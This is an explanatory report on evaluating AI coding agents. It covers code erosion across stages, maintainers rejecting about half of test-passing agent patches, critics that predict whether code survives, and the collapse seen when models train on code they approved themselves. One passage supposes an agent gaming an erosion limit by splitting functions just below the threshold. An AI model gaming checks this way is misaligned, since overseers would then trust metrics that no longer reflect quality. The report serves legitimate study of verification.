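No agent completed any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. The share of stages at which agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per stage more than doubled. Messy code may have contributed to this, but later stages may also have been harder, and the study doesn't separate the two. A strict acceptance gate would have rejected at least 85% of the stages, so these figures describe agents' code in general rather than accepted changes alone.

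Telling the agent to write cleaner code helps, but it can also reduce correctness and raise costs. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But it passed all the tests at only 18 stages instead of 29, and the cost per stage rose from \$1.51 to \$1.68. Across three models, such prompts mostly made the agents' initial code better but didn't slow its decline over later stages.

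An engineer could also put a limit on erosion in the acceptance gate, or schedule rounds in which the agent may only tidy the code and the verifier checks that it behaves the same as before. These rounds use as many resources as any others and add no features. The agent could also exploit a limit by cutting each complicated function into pieces just below the threshold, which would bring erosion down to zero but might make the program harder to follow.

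Security can decline in the same way, and *SlopCodeBench* doesn't measure it. A sorting routine that copies every customer list into a public log file still returns the right output. Security scanners and fuzzing can catch some of these faults, but a person has to decide which data the program may read and where the program may send it.

### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers, the people who look after a software project, judge a patch on more than whether it passes its tests. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified and had them review 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them.

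METR divided the agents' approval rates by that 68% to account for how much reviewers' standards vary. The adjusted approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some patches for style, but others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. When METR counted a patch as a success if it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, scores were again about half the test scores.

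METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents, but the agents did not get the comments and chance to revise that a human developer normally gets. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems, so the exact gap may be smaller for current agents. Assuming it has gone would be risky, because the tests do not reward an agent for closing it.

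One remedy is to write down what maintainers want. AI Beat (2026) describes FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. More than 20 maintainers wrote its tasks, with scoring guides that cover correct behaviour, regressions and other qualities. Each spent over 40 hours on this, for a total of more than 800 hours. An engineer with one project could write a much shorter guide and have a model apply it, but she would need to check the model's verdicts against her own. For changes that other people will maintain, it may be simpler to have a person review the few candidates that pass the verifier.

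### Predicting what happens after acceptance

OpenHands, a company that sells coding agents, tried to train a model to predict which changes people will keep. The model was a critic, which reads the record of an agent's work and estimates whether it succeeded. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 38,241 real conversations into about 152,000 pieces of work, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declared itself finished.

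One measure of success was whether the project merged the pull request containing the agent's work. The other was code survival, the share of the agent's added or changed lines that remained in the final merged version. If the agent wrote 100 lines and the user replaced 30 before merging, survival is 0.7. Only 6% of the pieces of work had a merge result and 4% had a survival figure. To learn from the rest, the critic also predicted 24 features that another model had labelled, such as whether the agent misunderstood the request or tested too little.

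The researchers scored the critics by AUC, the probability that a critic ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Critic trained on | Predicting merges | Predicting survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes alone | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and the 24 features | 0.58 | 0.69 |

In the lower two rows, each critic was trained on the outcome it predicted. The critics trained on benchmark tasks did no better than chance on real work, which suggests that a signal learned from test results may not carry over. But part of this failure may be because the critic was weak in general. The benchmark data had only 4,238 examples, and the resulting critic was also poor at choosing between attempts on SWE-bench. From eight attempts at a task, it picked a successful one 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9%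 for a random choice. The result also concerns a model that predicts verdicts, and the tests themselves might do better.

Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that survival is a better training signal than merging. *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), OpenHands' product announcement for the critic, supports this with the scores of 0.69 and 0.58. But each critic was predicting a different outcome, and survival may be easier to predict. Without the 24 features, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.65 and 0.64. When the critics with the features chose among eight attempts on SWE-bench, the one trained on survival succeeded 73.8% of the time and the one trained on merges 72.1%, a gap of two or three tasks out of 148. This evidence for survival is thin, though there is still good reason to prefer it because it credits each piece of work separately.

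Whether code actually survived was a more useful signal for choosing training data than the critic's predictions. Fine-tuning a model on work whose code had fully survived raised its SWE-bench score from 46.6% to 50.4%, while fine-tuning on work the critic selected raised it to 47.8%.

The engineer can collect similar evidence by recording, for each accepted change, whether anyone later reverted it, rewrote it or reported a bug. If changes with a clean pass do no better than the others, the verifier is measuring the wrong thing. This record is easy to keep, but it takes months to become useful and is biased, since some code survives only because nobody has looked at it. OpenHands' data tracks survival only up to the merge, so it misses bugs that appear later.

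### Training on code that the model approved

So far, the agent's weights have mostly stayed fixed. If developers also train the model on accepted code, mistakes in the verdicts can enter the model. This can happen even if developers don't deliberately train on accepted code, because agents' code ends up in public repositories that developers use to collect training data.

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested several ways of filtering such data. In each of five rounds, a small model wrote programs and the researchers trained it on 5,000 of them. Some runs had no filter. Others used an external filter, which accepted programs that compiled or that met fixed rules on length and repetition. In the remaining runs, the model scored 20,000 of its own programs and kept the quarter it scored highest.

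The argument against self-review is short. Let $p(c \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes program $c$ for task $x$, and let $r(x,c)$ be the probability that the filter accepts it. The accepted programs then follow

$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\,r(x,c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c' \mid x)\,r(x,c')}.$$

If the reviewer is equally likely to accept everything the model tends to write, $r$ is a constant and cancels out. That leaves $q = p$, so the review has no effect on the training data, however strict it appears.

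The table shows scores on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, before training and after five rounds.

| Model | Before | No filter | Best external filter | Best self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

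Every model got much worse whichever filter it used. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training requires external verification, but self-review finished ahead on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. On a second problem set, MBPP+, the runs with no filter did best for two of the four. The experiment shows that repeated training on its own code can seriously damage a model, but not that these external filters prevent the damage.

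The likely reason is that the external filters never tested whether a program was correct. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile filter raised the share of selected programs that ran, from 33.4% to 89.8%, but a program that runs can still give the wrong answer. The self-review kept the top quarter by rank, so it never became the constant filter in the proof, but a ranking unrelated to correctness would be just as useless. In the clearest failure, the model's scores for its own code rose while its benchmark results fell.

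The comparisons between filters rest on single runs of small, old models, and some results are erratic. Randomly reversing a fifth of the external filter's decisions slightly improved the final HumanEval result but sharply lowered the MBPP result. In another test, adding 5% fresh, verified data didn't help.

*Propose, Solve, Verify*, where a proof checker confirmed every solution, gives better evidence that training on a model's own code can work. Developers should therefore train only on code that has passed an independent test of correctness. This requires many more candidates than checking that code compiles. About 5,600 programs were enough to get 5,000 through the compile filter, but if only one in ten is correct, getting 5,000 correct programs takes 50,000 candidates. The accepted programs will also come mostly from easy tasks, so developers may have to generate extra attempts at the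 hard ones. After each round, they should test the model on held-out tasks and restore the previous weights if it has got worse.
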